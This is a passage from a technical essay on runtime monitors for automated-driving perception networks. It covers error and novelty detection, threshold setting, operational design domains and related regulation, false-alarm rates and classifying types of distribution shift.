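Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, avoid error labels by checking whether the network has found the features it needs for its task, which is locating the corners of a runway. They split the network's features into 512 simple components and trained a classifier to judge, mostly from components that respond to runway structure, whether an image contains a runway. The classifier needed only 34 components and had an AUROC of 0.96. But the negative examples were crops with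 all four runway corners outside the picture, so the test gives little evidence about wrong answers when the runway is in view. Valentin and colleagues also use "out-of-model-scope" differently, to mean that the relevant features are absent, not that the output is wrong.

For a fleet of cars, it may be enough to know that errors have become more common in some city, without knowing which frames are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a shift increases the network's expected loss too far above its normal level. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that some earlier methods of this kind also react to harmless shifts, because they assume that any shift increases the error. These methods could help a carmaker decide when to retrain,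 but they can't replace a monitor that judges each frame, because they look at many inputs together.

### Deciding which errors count

Taken literally, the definition of model scope doesn't work for segmentation. A network almost never gets all two million pixels of a frame right, so nearly every frame would be out-of-model-scope, usually because of an error like a ragged edge between a tree and a wall. Engineers have to decide which errors matter before they can build or test a monitor, so the criterion is less clear than Guérin and colleagues claim.

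*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that finds road users by lidar. It counts a frame as an error only if the detector misses a road user in a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, so a missed car in a side street doesn't count. The monitor summarises each channel of the detector's internal activations with five statistics, including the mean and the maximum, and tracks them over four frames.

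The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used a single frame. At the threshold that catches 95% of the error frames, it also flags 76% of the good ones. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained an error, so the monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Errors make up 18% of the flagged frames and 15% of all frames, so an alarm adds very little information. Confidence did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that busy scenes contain both more missed objects and more confident detections.

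The corridor is still only a rough measure of danger, because a parked car within it may be no threat and a cyclist about to enter it may be a serious one. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for monitoring safety properties directly, because systems that abstain at every shift are too cautious to be useful.

### Choosing a threshold for unforeseen errors

A monitor tuned on known errors may fail on new kinds. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested one part of this problem, the choice of threshold. They used the same three small-image datasets as Guérin and colleagues and the same kinds of novelty, which they call threats. For each of 24 monitors and nine threats, they set the threshold in four ways: on normal images alone, and on normal images plus examples of the threat being tested, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

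Thresholds worked best when the researchers had examples of the coming threat, which engineers won't have for a truly new one. The eight other threats were a poor substitute. Their scores were so varied that the resulting threshold was often much too strict or too lenient. Without knowledge of the threat, it was better to use only normal images, including the few that the network gets wrong, and to maximise the g-mean:

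$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of errors caught} \times \text{share of correct outputs accepted}}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs has a g-mean of 0.85, and one that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero. When errors are frequent in the tuning data, a monitor that rejects everything can still have a high F1 score, which is the more common measure. In 116 of 864 early experiments, maximising F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image.

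Dang and colleagues' result concerns only the threshold, so it doesn't show that the scores rank new errors badly. But it does cast doubt on published results from researchers who tuned and tested their thresholds on the same kind of novelty.

Setting a threshold takes a lot of data, even for familiar errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends a large held-out set and conservative thresholds with statistical guarantees on coverage, the share of inputs that the monitor accepts. If a monitor accepts 100 independent held-out frames and the predictions on all of them are correct, the true error rate on accepted frames could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 frames, the limit is 0.3%. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so a long recording of one street provides much less evidence than the same number of independent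 frames.

A fixed threshold can also become invalid. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) starts with a range of thresholds and keeps testing them as data arrive. As the share of outliers grew in one experiment, fewer thresholds met the risk limit, and after a sudden, complete shift, none did. The monitor can then only report that the network is unreliable.

### When an error monitor fails along with the network

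The best recent evidence against relying only on error detection comes from a study of aircraft landings, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). They trained a detector to draw a box around the runway in images of a landing approach. They counted its output as wrong if it drew a false box, no box or a box that overlapped the runway too little.

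The novelty monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the range of the training images. The model-scope monitor checks whether the values the detector computes just before its output resemble those of correct detections in training. The tests of both monitors used 2,212 ordinary images and altered copies of them.

The table converts their results into the share of images each monitor flagged and the share of its alarms that were justified. The second column shows how often the detector is wrong, which is also the share of alarms that would be justified if a monitor flagged images at random.

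| Test images | Detector wrong | Novelty monitor: flagged | Novelty monitor: justified | Model-scope monitor: flagged | Model-scope monitor: justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 25% | 14% | 40% |
| Strong blur | 62% | 100% | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 82% | 13% | 36% |

On ordinary images and in fog, the novelty monitor's alarms were no better than random at finding errors. The monitor recognised foggy images but not which of them the detector got wrong. The model-scope monitor's alarms were justified much more often, but it flagged few images and caught only a fifth of the errors on ordinary ones.

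Strong noise reversed the results. The novelty monitor rejected every image, which was usually correct because the detector was wrong on 82% of them. The model-scope monitor flagged only 13%, and its alarms were justified less than half as often as random ones would have been. This is probably because it examines the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the detector draws none. Dario and colleagues say more generally that such monitors are sensitive to the same disturbances as the network they monitor.

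The novelty monitor was very simple, and one using a foundation model might have separated harmful fog from harmless fog better. The experiment also tested only one small detector, on computer-generated images. But the model-scope monitor's weakness probably applies to cars too, since many driving monitors use the perception network's own features or outputs. Henriksson and colleagues' score, which compares PSPNet's outputs with its usual correct ones, weakened in much the same way on American streets.

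Dario and colleagues therefore run the novelty monitor first and the model-scope monitor on whatever passes. On ordinary images, the two together caught about a third of the errors, nearly the sum of what each caught alone, so they mostly caught different errors. They also rejected 20% of all images needlessly. Many of these needless rejections came from the novelty monitor, which rejects unusual images regardless of how well the detector performs on them. A carmaker could reduce them by first measuring the network's errors under each kind of shift, as in the risk-coverage test. Novelty alone would then trigger an alarm only for shifts that make the network wrong most of the time, such as strong noise, and the error monitor would handle milder ones, such as medium fog.

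## What can the operational design domain settle?

A car designed for snow-free streets should stop driving itself in a snowstorm, even if the perception network labels every vehicle correctly, because nobody has shown that its brakes, planner and other sensors can cope with snow. An error monitor would not raise an alarm in this case, and neither would a novelty monitor if the training set included snow. The operational design domain (ODD) therefore gives a monitor a standard that depends on neither novelty nor likely error. This standard works well for weather, light and place, but much less well for objects.

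### How engineers write a design domain

The usual definition of the operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it in nearly the same words, as the operating conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include limits on environment, place and time of day, and features of the traffic or road that must be present or absent.

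ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a common set of attributes. It groups them into scenery, such as road types and junctions, environmental conditions, such as rain and light, and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. For each attribute, engineers state a permitted range or exclude certain values. If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the current values and $R_1,\dots,R_n$ the permitted ranges, the vehicle is inside its ODD when

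$$a_1 \in R_1 \;\text{ and }\; a_2 \in R_2 \;\text{ and }\; \dots \;\text{ and }\; a_n \in R_n$$

A vehicle is outside its operational design domain if any single value is out of range. Ranges can depend on one another. For example, a manufacturer might permit up to 5 mm of rain an hour at 50 km/h but only 2 mm at 80 km/h.

Engineers also have to decide how to treat conditions that the description doesn't mention. If it permits everything it doesn't exclude, the car may drive in hail when hail was left off the list. Under a stricter rule that permits only the listed conditions, the car must stop. The stricter rule is safer for weather but impractical for objects, since no maker will list every object a car could meet, such as a wheelbarrow or a mattress.

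UN Regulation 157, for example, allows automated lane keeping only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions, according to the copy published by MarkLines. The original text also limited the speed to 60 km/h. A map can record which roads qualify, but a qualifying road may still have pedestrians on it. If someone climbs out of a broken-down car on the motorway, the automated vehicle behind is still inside its ODD.

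### What the standards ask about unknown conditions

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. It divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Makers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They don't have to find every one. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of analysis to machine learning. Makers who follow it set safety requirements for their training and test data and look for shortcomings in the data.

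Neither standard could reasonably require complete coverage. An ODD with ten attributes at four levels each has $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million, combinations. Covering each with 100 labelled images would take about 105 million images, while Cityscapes has 5,000 with fine labels. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a complete ODD because the data have so many dimensions.

Checking pairs of conditions is more realistic. The same ten attributes have only 720 pairs of values, such as rain with dusk, and a manufacturer can ensure that each pair occurs in the data. But a network may handle every pair and still fail on a combination of three, such as wet cobblestones at dusk.

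### What the law requires at the boundary

The EU rules apply to driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes and to automated parking. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle must recognise the ODD's conditions, including rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog, road markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. It must also detect when it no longer meets one of these conditions and anticipate when it will leave the ODD.

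At a boundary, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the operator, if it has one. In this manoeuvre, it slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

None of these conditions is a type of object in the road. The same annex separately requires the vehicle to detect and respond to debris and lost cargo within its ODD. So under EU law, a manufacturer can't argue that an unfamiliar crate in the lane took the car outside its ODD.

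*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated parking, also allows a car to continue at once if it only appears to leave its ODD, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is inside.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two texts as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to session reports in its *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for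 the market.

Under Regulation 185, the safety case must show "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and name the metrics and targets that support that claim. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes this passage and gives January 2027 as the starting date. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The requirement's effect will depend largely on what approval authorities accept as "reasonable".

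Officials are also still working on the guidance for vehicles outside their ODD. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* replaces the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording better fits cases such as a sudden snow shower, which can put a vehicle outside its ODD without anyone breaking a rule.

The United States voted for the UN rules, but they don't yet bind American manufacturers. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in the relevant treaty starts its own process and can report that it is unable to adopt the text. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). As of that July notice,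 no federal performance standard covered a vehicle that leaves its ODD.

Before deploying driverless cars in California, a maker must certify to the state's DMV that it has tested them for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. That is about one mile for every 21 combinations in the ten-attribute example. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the department can also restrict a fleet's locations, speed or weather conditions for public safety.

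### Inside the domain, or covered by training?

A condition can be inside the ODD but missing from the training data, or in the training data but outside the ODD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) draw the world as a region W, the ODD as a smaller region C within it, and the part the trained model covers as a region M within C. For a car that can drive anywhere, C fills W.

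Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare sign with only a few training images is inside the ODD but outside M, which makes it a data gap. M also has holes, labeled B, where the network failed to learn despite adequate training data. For instance, developers may choose the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a network that never learned one sign.

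The diagram makes "out of distribution" (OOD) less ambiguous because it shows what an input is being compared with. The Chinese sign is OOD relative to the ODD, and the rare sign is OOD relative to the model. Hodge and colleagues also describe the holes in M as OOD relative to the model, but "out-of-model-scope" is a clearer term for these, since the training data did contain the sign.

Because M lies entirely inside C, the drawing has no place for conditions that the training data cover but the ODD excludes. Dario and colleagues, who studied aircraft landings, draw their regions the same way, but they note that in theory the two regions are unrelated. For example, when they wrote an ODD for their runway detector, only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in an existing training set met it, and they discarded the other 36%. Carmakers are likely to have the same mismatch if they use public datasets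 or networks pre-trained on pictures from the web.

All four combinations are therefore possible, and each requires something different:

| | Example | In development | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD, covered by training** | A common European sign in daylight | Test for the errors that remain | Drive normally, with a check for likely errors |
| **Inside, not covered** | A rare European sign | Collect images, or narrow the ODD before release | Warn if the network is likely to be wrong, and save the images |
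| **Outside, covered** | Snow, for a no-snow car whose training set includes snowy streets | Don't count these images as evidence of safety inside the ODD | Leave automated driving, even if perception seems to work |
| **Outside, not covered** | A road in China, for a car made for Europe | Test that the car recognises the exit | Leave automated driving |

A novelty monitor does worst in conditions that are outside the operational design domain (ODD) but covered by training, because the image looks familiar even though the car should stop. Hodge and colleagues nevertheless assign out-of-distribution (OOD) detection the task of identifying when the car leaves the ODD. For many conditions, a thermometer or a map would be more reliable.

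### Three monitors for three boundaries

Dario and colleagues give each boundary its own monitor, a division that also applies to cars.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| **ODD** | Whether the vehicle meets the written conditions | Mostly other sensors |
| **Training distribution** | Whether the input resembles the training data | The image itself |
| **Model scope** | Whether the network behaves as it does when it is right | The network's features or outputs |

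An ODD monitor is easier to verify than a learned score because it mostly applies written rules. In the landing test, the rules required the aircraft to be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal. They also limited its sideways angle, roll, pitch and yaw.

Under this division, softmax confidence, the energy score and any distance computed from the network's own features are model-scope monitors. Dario and colleagues argue that an unusual value of such a score can come from either an unusual image or the network's misreading of an ordinary one. Sorting monitors by their inputs is sensible, but it doesn't determine their purpose. An unknown-object detector that uses the energy score is still meant to find new objects.

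The next table adds the ODD monitor to the results for ordinary images, where the runway detector was wrong 20% of the time:

| Monitors in use | Share of errors caught | Images rejected needlessly | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| Training distribution | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Model scope | 20% | 7% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31% | 24% |

The detector was wrong on 22% of the images that the ODD monitor flagged, hardly more often than on images in general, so an ODD alarm gave almost no information about errors. The monitor is still useful for enforcing the limits within which the maker vouches for the system, but engineers can't rely on it to detect errors.

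Dario and colleagues conclude from the combined result that the three monitors complement each other. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the monitors had flagged images independently of each other, each with its own success rate from the table, together they would have caught 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% they did catch. They also needlessly rejected almost a third of all images.

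The written ODD in this experiment also requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The images had no weather records, so the monitor could check only position and angles. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, every foggy image fell outside the written ODD, but the monitor could not detect this. An ODD limit is of little use on the road unless the vehicle can measure the condition it restricts.

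### Seven novelties in one invented domain

Suppose a maker of robotaxis writes this ODD:

- **Place:** mapped streets in Rotterdam and Antwerp with speed limits up to 50 km/h.
- **Weather:** rain up to 5 mm an hour, and no snow in the air or on the road.
- **Light:** day, dusk, and night on streets with lamps.
- **Camera:** one named model in one approved position.

Strictly speaking, the camera is part of the vehicle, not an operating condition. The maker can still list it in the same document as the operating conditions, because the test results hold only for that camera.

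| Novelty | Inside the ODD? | Covered by training? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet dusk | yes | no | Warn until tests show that the network copes |
| First snow | no | no | Leave automated driving |
| A third city | no | perhaps | Don't enter |
| Lost cargo in the lane | yes | no | Raise an alarm |
| An odd advertising pillar beside the road | yes | no | No alarm |
| A replacement camera of another model | no | no | Block automated driving until the maker has tested it |
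| A new scooter design | yes | partly | Raise an alarm only if the network gets it wrong |

The training set contains rain by day and dry streets at dusk, but not rain at dusk. The maker has promised that the car can drive in these conditions, so the car hasn't left its operational design domain. Checking every pair of conditions would have exposed the gap before release. If a test such as the risk-coverage test shows that the network works well enough in rain at dusk, the novelty is harmless and the maker can remove the warning. Otherwise the maker has to collect images and retrain the network, or exclude rain at dusk from the domain in the meantime.

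In the first-snow case, the ODD excludes snow, so the car should stop driving itself however well the network performs. The EU rules require the car to anticipate snowfall, and a forecast and a thermometer can help it do so. To detect snow already lying on a side street, the car may also need its cameras, because the sky can be clear and the air above freezing.

If the operational design domain covers only Antwerp and Rotterdam, satellite positioning and a map are enough to identify a trip to a third city, and the route planner can refuse it before it begins. Camera images are a poor guide because a street in Ghent may look just like one in Antwerp, while a new office district in Rotterdam may be unlike anything in the training set.

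When there is lost cargo in the lane, the car is still inside its ODD, and a maker subject to EU rules is responsible for handling debris there. But the ODD doesn't help the car detect the cargo. That takes an unknown-object detector or another sensor such as lidar.

**An odd advertising pillar.** Like the cargo, the pillar is inside the ODD and missing from the training set, but the cargo lies in the car's path and the pillar stands beside that path. The ODD contains no information about whether an object is in the car's path, so the monitor needs to know where the car is going. An alarm would be justified if the pillar carried a life-size photograph of a pedestrian and the network reported a person about to cross.

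When a car's camera is replaced, the car's software can compare the new camera's part number with the approved list before the car moves. An identical camera needs only calibration. A different model might cause a whole-image monitor to flag every frame, since one such monitor separated Audi's recordings of German streets from Cityscapes almost perfectly. Once the carmaker has tested and approved the new model, those alarms would serve no purpose, and the carmaker would have to refit the monitor.

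The EU rules name scooters among the road users and make no exception for new designs. The network's class list determines whether a new scooter design counts as semantic or covariate shift, but it doesn't determine whether the monitor should flag it. If the network labels the scooter as a two-wheeler, no alarm is needed. If it draws no box or labels the scooter as part of a wall, an alarm is justified.

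The ODD settles the cases of the snow, the third city and the camera. For the other four, it shows only that the maker must handle them. Whether the car needs an alarm depends on where an object is and whether the network is likely to be wrong.

### Could a domain list every object?

Adding a list of permitted objects to the ODD wouldn't help with the remaining cases on the road. Under such a list, lost cargo would put the car outside its ODD, but the car would have to detect the cargo to determine that, and detecting it was the original problem. Rain and position are different because the car can measure them without relying on the perception network.

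Such a list would also defeat the purpose of automated driving. The UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, distinguish automated systems by their ability to manage, without a driver's help, all situations reasonably expected within the ODD. These situations include debris, which is reasonably expected on almost any road.

Another difficulty is that objects from a country the ODD excludes can still turn up inside the ODD. The Chinese traffic sign is outside a European ODD when it stands on a road in China. But if the same sign hangs outside a restaurant in Rotterdam, a car that passes it is inside its ODD and should ignore the sign.

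The EU's parking amendment takes a more practical approach, requiring the maker to specify a "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers then place an object of that size in the car's path, including behind curves and on ramps, and the car must stop for it. A maker could similarly specify that the car must stop for any solid object above a stated height in its path. This rule would cover crates and mattresses without naming them, and lidar could detect them without classifying them. However, the parking rules apply only up to 30 km/h, and at higher speeds the car must detect the same object from much further away.

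### What does moderate rain look like?

An ODD can easily specify "moderate rain", but the condition is hard to recognise in an image. On a common weather scale, the term means 2.5 to 7.6 mm an hour. At 5 mm an hour, a camera may record drops on the lens, spray from a lorry and bright reflections, or hardly any of these, depending on the light, the wind and the traffic. The road also stays wet after the rain stops. Most of the rain images in ACDC show roads in this state, so an ODD that excluded rain would still include them unless it also excluded wet roads.

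Dario and colleagues note that limits on the vehicle's circumstances don't always match limits in the image data, and that engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions in advance. Some researchers therefore translate the ODD into properties of the image. For example, a carmaker could require a minimum contrast at 50 metres. That would be closer to what the network needs, but it would also make the ODD monitor more like an ordinary novelty monitor.

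Direct measurement avoids much of this difficulty. A car can get its position from satellites and a map, and the light level and temperature from simple sensors. Rain is harder to measure because a windscreen sensor detects drops hitting the glass, not rainfall on the ground. If drops fall at 7 m/s and the car drives at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), an upright pane collects twice as much water as the same area of road. At a red light in still air, it collects almost none. The software has to correct for speed, and wind and the slope of the windscreen complicate the correction.

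Measurement error also makes the usable ODD smaller than the written one. Suppose the corrected rain estimate has a standard error of 0.5 mm an hour. If the maker wants a 95% chance of detecting an exit when the true rate reaches 5 mm an hour, the car has to react at a reading of about 4.2 mm an hour, so it will sometimes stop in rain that the ODD permits.

A rain gauge, however accurate, can't detect whether a drop on the lens hides a pedestrian. Even when rainfall is within the permitted range, the car still needs a monitor that checks the image or the network's output.

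### Could a maker shrink the domain on paper?

Under EU rules the maker sets the ODD's boundaries, so a company whose network fails at wet dusk could exclude wet dusk instead of improving the network. That is often the right decision, provided that the car refuses to drive itself in those conditions. A company could abuse this freedom by excluding conditions that the car can't detect, which would protect the company after a crash without helping to prevent one. It would be even worse to limit the ODD to "conditions in which perception works reliably", because then, by definition, no perception failure could occur inside it.

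A regulator could prevent this by accepting an exclusion only if the car can detect it without relying on the network the exclusion is meant to protect. "No snowfall" would pass if the car had a suitable weather sensor, but "no unusual objects" and "no difficult light" would fail. EU rules already require part of this, since the vehicle must recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain and anticipate when it will leave. The vehicle must also record each minimal risk manoeuvre and, as appropriate, the reason for it, so a regulator can see how often a car reaches the limits its maker set.

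Narrow limits also cost the maker money, because a robotaxi earns nothing while it is outside its ODD. Commercial pressure may therefore push makers more towards an ODD that is too wide than one that is too narrow. NHTSA expects many automated services to start in a small area at low speed and expand over time. When a maker adds snow to its ODD, the car is expected to drive on snowy streets it used to avoid, although the update changes neither the streets nor the network. Unless the maker has already included snow in the training images and tests, the update creates a data gap.

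## What should follow an alarm, and how many alarms are affordable?

When a car leaves its ODD, it must stop driving itself. Most alarms will come inside the ODD, where the right response depends on the kind of shift. If there is a mattress in the lane 40 metres ahead, the car should brake hard, because lowering its speed for the rest of the trip would come too late. In fog, it should lower its speed for the rest of the trip, because braking hard at every foggy frame risks a rear-end crash.

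### Seconds, trips and software updates

Sinha and colleagues divide the problem into three timescales: real-time decisions, a whole task or trip, and a cycle of deployment, evaluation and retraining that takes months. Unknown objects, lasting changes of conditions and harmless novelty fit these timescales fairly well.

A car has only seconds to respond to an unknown object in its lane. At 50 km/h, it reaches a crate 60 metres ahead in 4.3 seconds. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop, so it has about 2.6 seconds to confirm the alarm before braking. At 100 km/h, even braking at 7 m/s² takes 55 metres, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds. Steering around the crate may be better if the next lane is free, but the planner needs the crate's position to do that, which a whole-image monitor can't provide.

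A lasting change of conditions leaves more time to respond, and the response should be gentler. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the network reliably finds a stopped car from 100 metres to 40. With a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time falls from about 112 km/h to 64 km/h. The car can slow down accordingly and give more weight to sensors that the fog affects less, such as radar. If that isn't enough, it can hand over to a driver, or, in a robotaxi, ask for remote help or plan a stop.

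Stopping in a live lane is risky, so a planned stop should normally be in a lay-by or side street. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal US crashes involved Teslas standing still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor played any part.

Harmless novelty needs no response on the road, only a saved image for later training. But a thousand cars that each drive eight hours a day, capture ten frames a second and save 5% of them would collect 14.4 million images daily, so engineers would have to select which ones to label.

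### How many alarms are real?

A camera at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. Suppose one frame in 100,000 shows a hazard and the monitor catches 95% of those frames. That makes 0.34 correct alarms an hour, and the false ones swamp them:

| | 0.1% of normal frames flagged | 5% of normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms an hour | 36 | 1,800 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.94% | 0.02% |
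| False runs of three alarms an hour, if frames are independent | 0.00004 | 4.5 |
| The same, if 98% of false alarms lead to another in the next frame | 35 | 1,729 |

The 5% column uses the setting at which Keser and colleagues report the misses of their whole-image monitors, a threshold that passes 95% of normal frames. This setting is useful for comparing monitors, but a car could not brake for 1,800 false alarms an hour.

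The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. If braking always prevents the harm from a hazard, then at the lower rate it is worth braking at every alarm only when a missed hazard is more than about 105 times as harmful as a needless stop. At the higher rate, it must be about 5,300 times as harmful. That second figure is very hard to justify, because a needless emergency stop on a motorway can kill someone. Easing off the accelerator for a second does almost no harm, so it may be worthwhile even when nearly all alarms are false. A car can therefore respond in steps, starting gently and braking harder as the evidence grows.

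The usual way to gather that evidence is to wait for several alarms in a row. If each normal frame raises a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $k$ in a row is $p^k$. Requiring three in a row reduces 1,800 false alarms an hour to 4.5, and 36 an hour to about one in three years of continuous driving. It also delays the response by 0.2 seconds after the first alarm, or about 6 metres at 100 km/h, which is just too long in the crate example.

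But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If $q$ is the chance that a false alarm leads to another in the next frame, the chance of $k$ in a row is

$$p\,q^{\,k-1}$$

With $q = 0.98$, the three-in-a-row rule removes only 4% of the false alarms. In the extreme case of persistent fog, three minutes of fog in an hour make up 5% of the frames, and if the monitor flags all 1,800 of them, the rule removes two. A longer wait doesn't help much either, because fog lasts much longer than the monitor could acceptably wait before flagging a crate.

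Misses also tend to occur in consecutive frames. If they were independent, a monitor that catches 95% of the frames containing a hazard would almost certainly catch three in a row at some point while the hazard is in view. But a grey plank that looks like asphalt in one frame will probably look like asphalt in the next, so the monitor may miss it in every frame until the car hits it.

Counting episodes is more sensible than counting frames. The three minutes of fog are one event, and the car should respond to it once, by slowing down. Hazards also come in episodes. If each hazard stays in view for three seconds and one frame in 100,000 shows a hazard, the car meets one every 83 hours of driving. At the lower false-alarm rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in that time.

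*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) designs the alarm and the response together. Its controller always keeps a safe fallback available and switches to it when the alarm goes off. A monitor that always triggered the fallback would be safe but useless, so the paper sets the threshold by conformal inference, a rank-based method. In the simplest version, engineers collect the novelty scores from 99 recorded perception faults and set the threshold at the fifth lowest. If the next fault comes from the same source as the recorded ones, the monitor catches it with at least 95% probability.

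The calibration data in that paper are whole trajectories instead of single frames, so the frames within one drive don't have to be independent. The drives must still be independent of each other and resemble future drives, so the guarantee doesn't hold in a kind of weather missing from the recordings. It also covers only missed faults. The number of false alarms depends on how well the score separates faults from normal driving.

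### Can a monitor tell what kind of shift it has found?

The choice between braking and slowing down depends on the kind of shift, which a single novelty score can't identify. In the earlier example, the foggy road had an energy of −4.2 and the deer −4.0. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, for any single score there are two different shifts that produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no threshold can separate them.

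The paper's own method, DISC, replaces the single score with a long list of numbers. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from normal images. DISC adds noise to a new picture $x$ at several strengths $\sigma$, lets the model $D_\sigma$ clean up each noisy version $x_\sigma$, and compares the two:

$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,\, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big)$$

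Each $d^{(m)}$ measures a different aspect, such as pixel error, structure, perceived similarity or texture. With six measures at ten noise levels, for example, each picture gets 60 numbers. Different shifts should produce different patterns in these numbers, because heavy noise hides fine detail and leaves only coarse content to compare. A small classifier learns the patterns from labelled examples of each shift.

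The researchers tested DISC on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five kinds of shift each. For CIFAR-10, these were adversarial attacks, mirrored pictures, pictures with a fifth of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. In the table, AUROC measures ordinary detection, and "type" is the share of pictures the classifier assigned to the right kind of shift. Random guessing would score 20% on "type" if the five kinds were equally common.

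| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 type | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.82 | 43% | 0.51 | 23% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 50% | 0.64 | 19% |
| All ordinary scores together | – | 71% | – | 34% |
| DISC | 0.83 | 71% | 0.74 | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, a classifier that used all the ordinary scores at once did as well as DISC. Much of the benefit there therefore comes from using several scores instead of one. A car that already computes energy and a feature distance could get some of that benefit with almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, however, the diffusion model made a large difference.

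For a car, 62% is still too low to decide between an emergency stop and a lower speed, and the result is weak evidence about roads. The classifier needs labelled examples of every kind of shift, and each dataset or type of damage counts as a separate kind, so the test didn't measure how well it separates semantic from covariate shift. Telling digits from photographs is also much easier than telling a flood from a wet road. DISC needs more computation than an ordinary score too, because the model has to clean up each picture several times. That is a bigger problem for braking than for weather, which a car could check every few seconds.

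Simpler clues may often be enough to tell semantic shift from covariate shift on the road. An alarm that covers a small patch of the image and grows as the car approaches suggests an object, while one that covers most of the frame for half a minute suggests fog or a dirty lens. These clues fail in mixed cases such as a deer in fog, where the car has to slow down for the fog and rely on another sensor to detect the deer.

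### Ranking novelty by danger

The response also depends on whether the novelty matters to the drive. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot, not just the accuracy of one network. For a delivery drone, for example, they could judge a prediction by how well the drone lands. Sinha and colleagues also propose that a monitor use information from the entire system to warn of a failure before it happens. Their paper is a research agenda and contains no tests, but it gives a reason to connect the monitor to the planner.

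Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, built a simple version of this idea. Their detector doesn't name objects at all. It labels each one "harmful" or "harmless" according to whether it overlaps a danger zone in front of the car. The zone is about as wide as a lane, turns with the steering angle and has a depth in metres of

$$\text{depth} = 2 \times \text{speed (m/s)} + \text{minimum safe distance}$$

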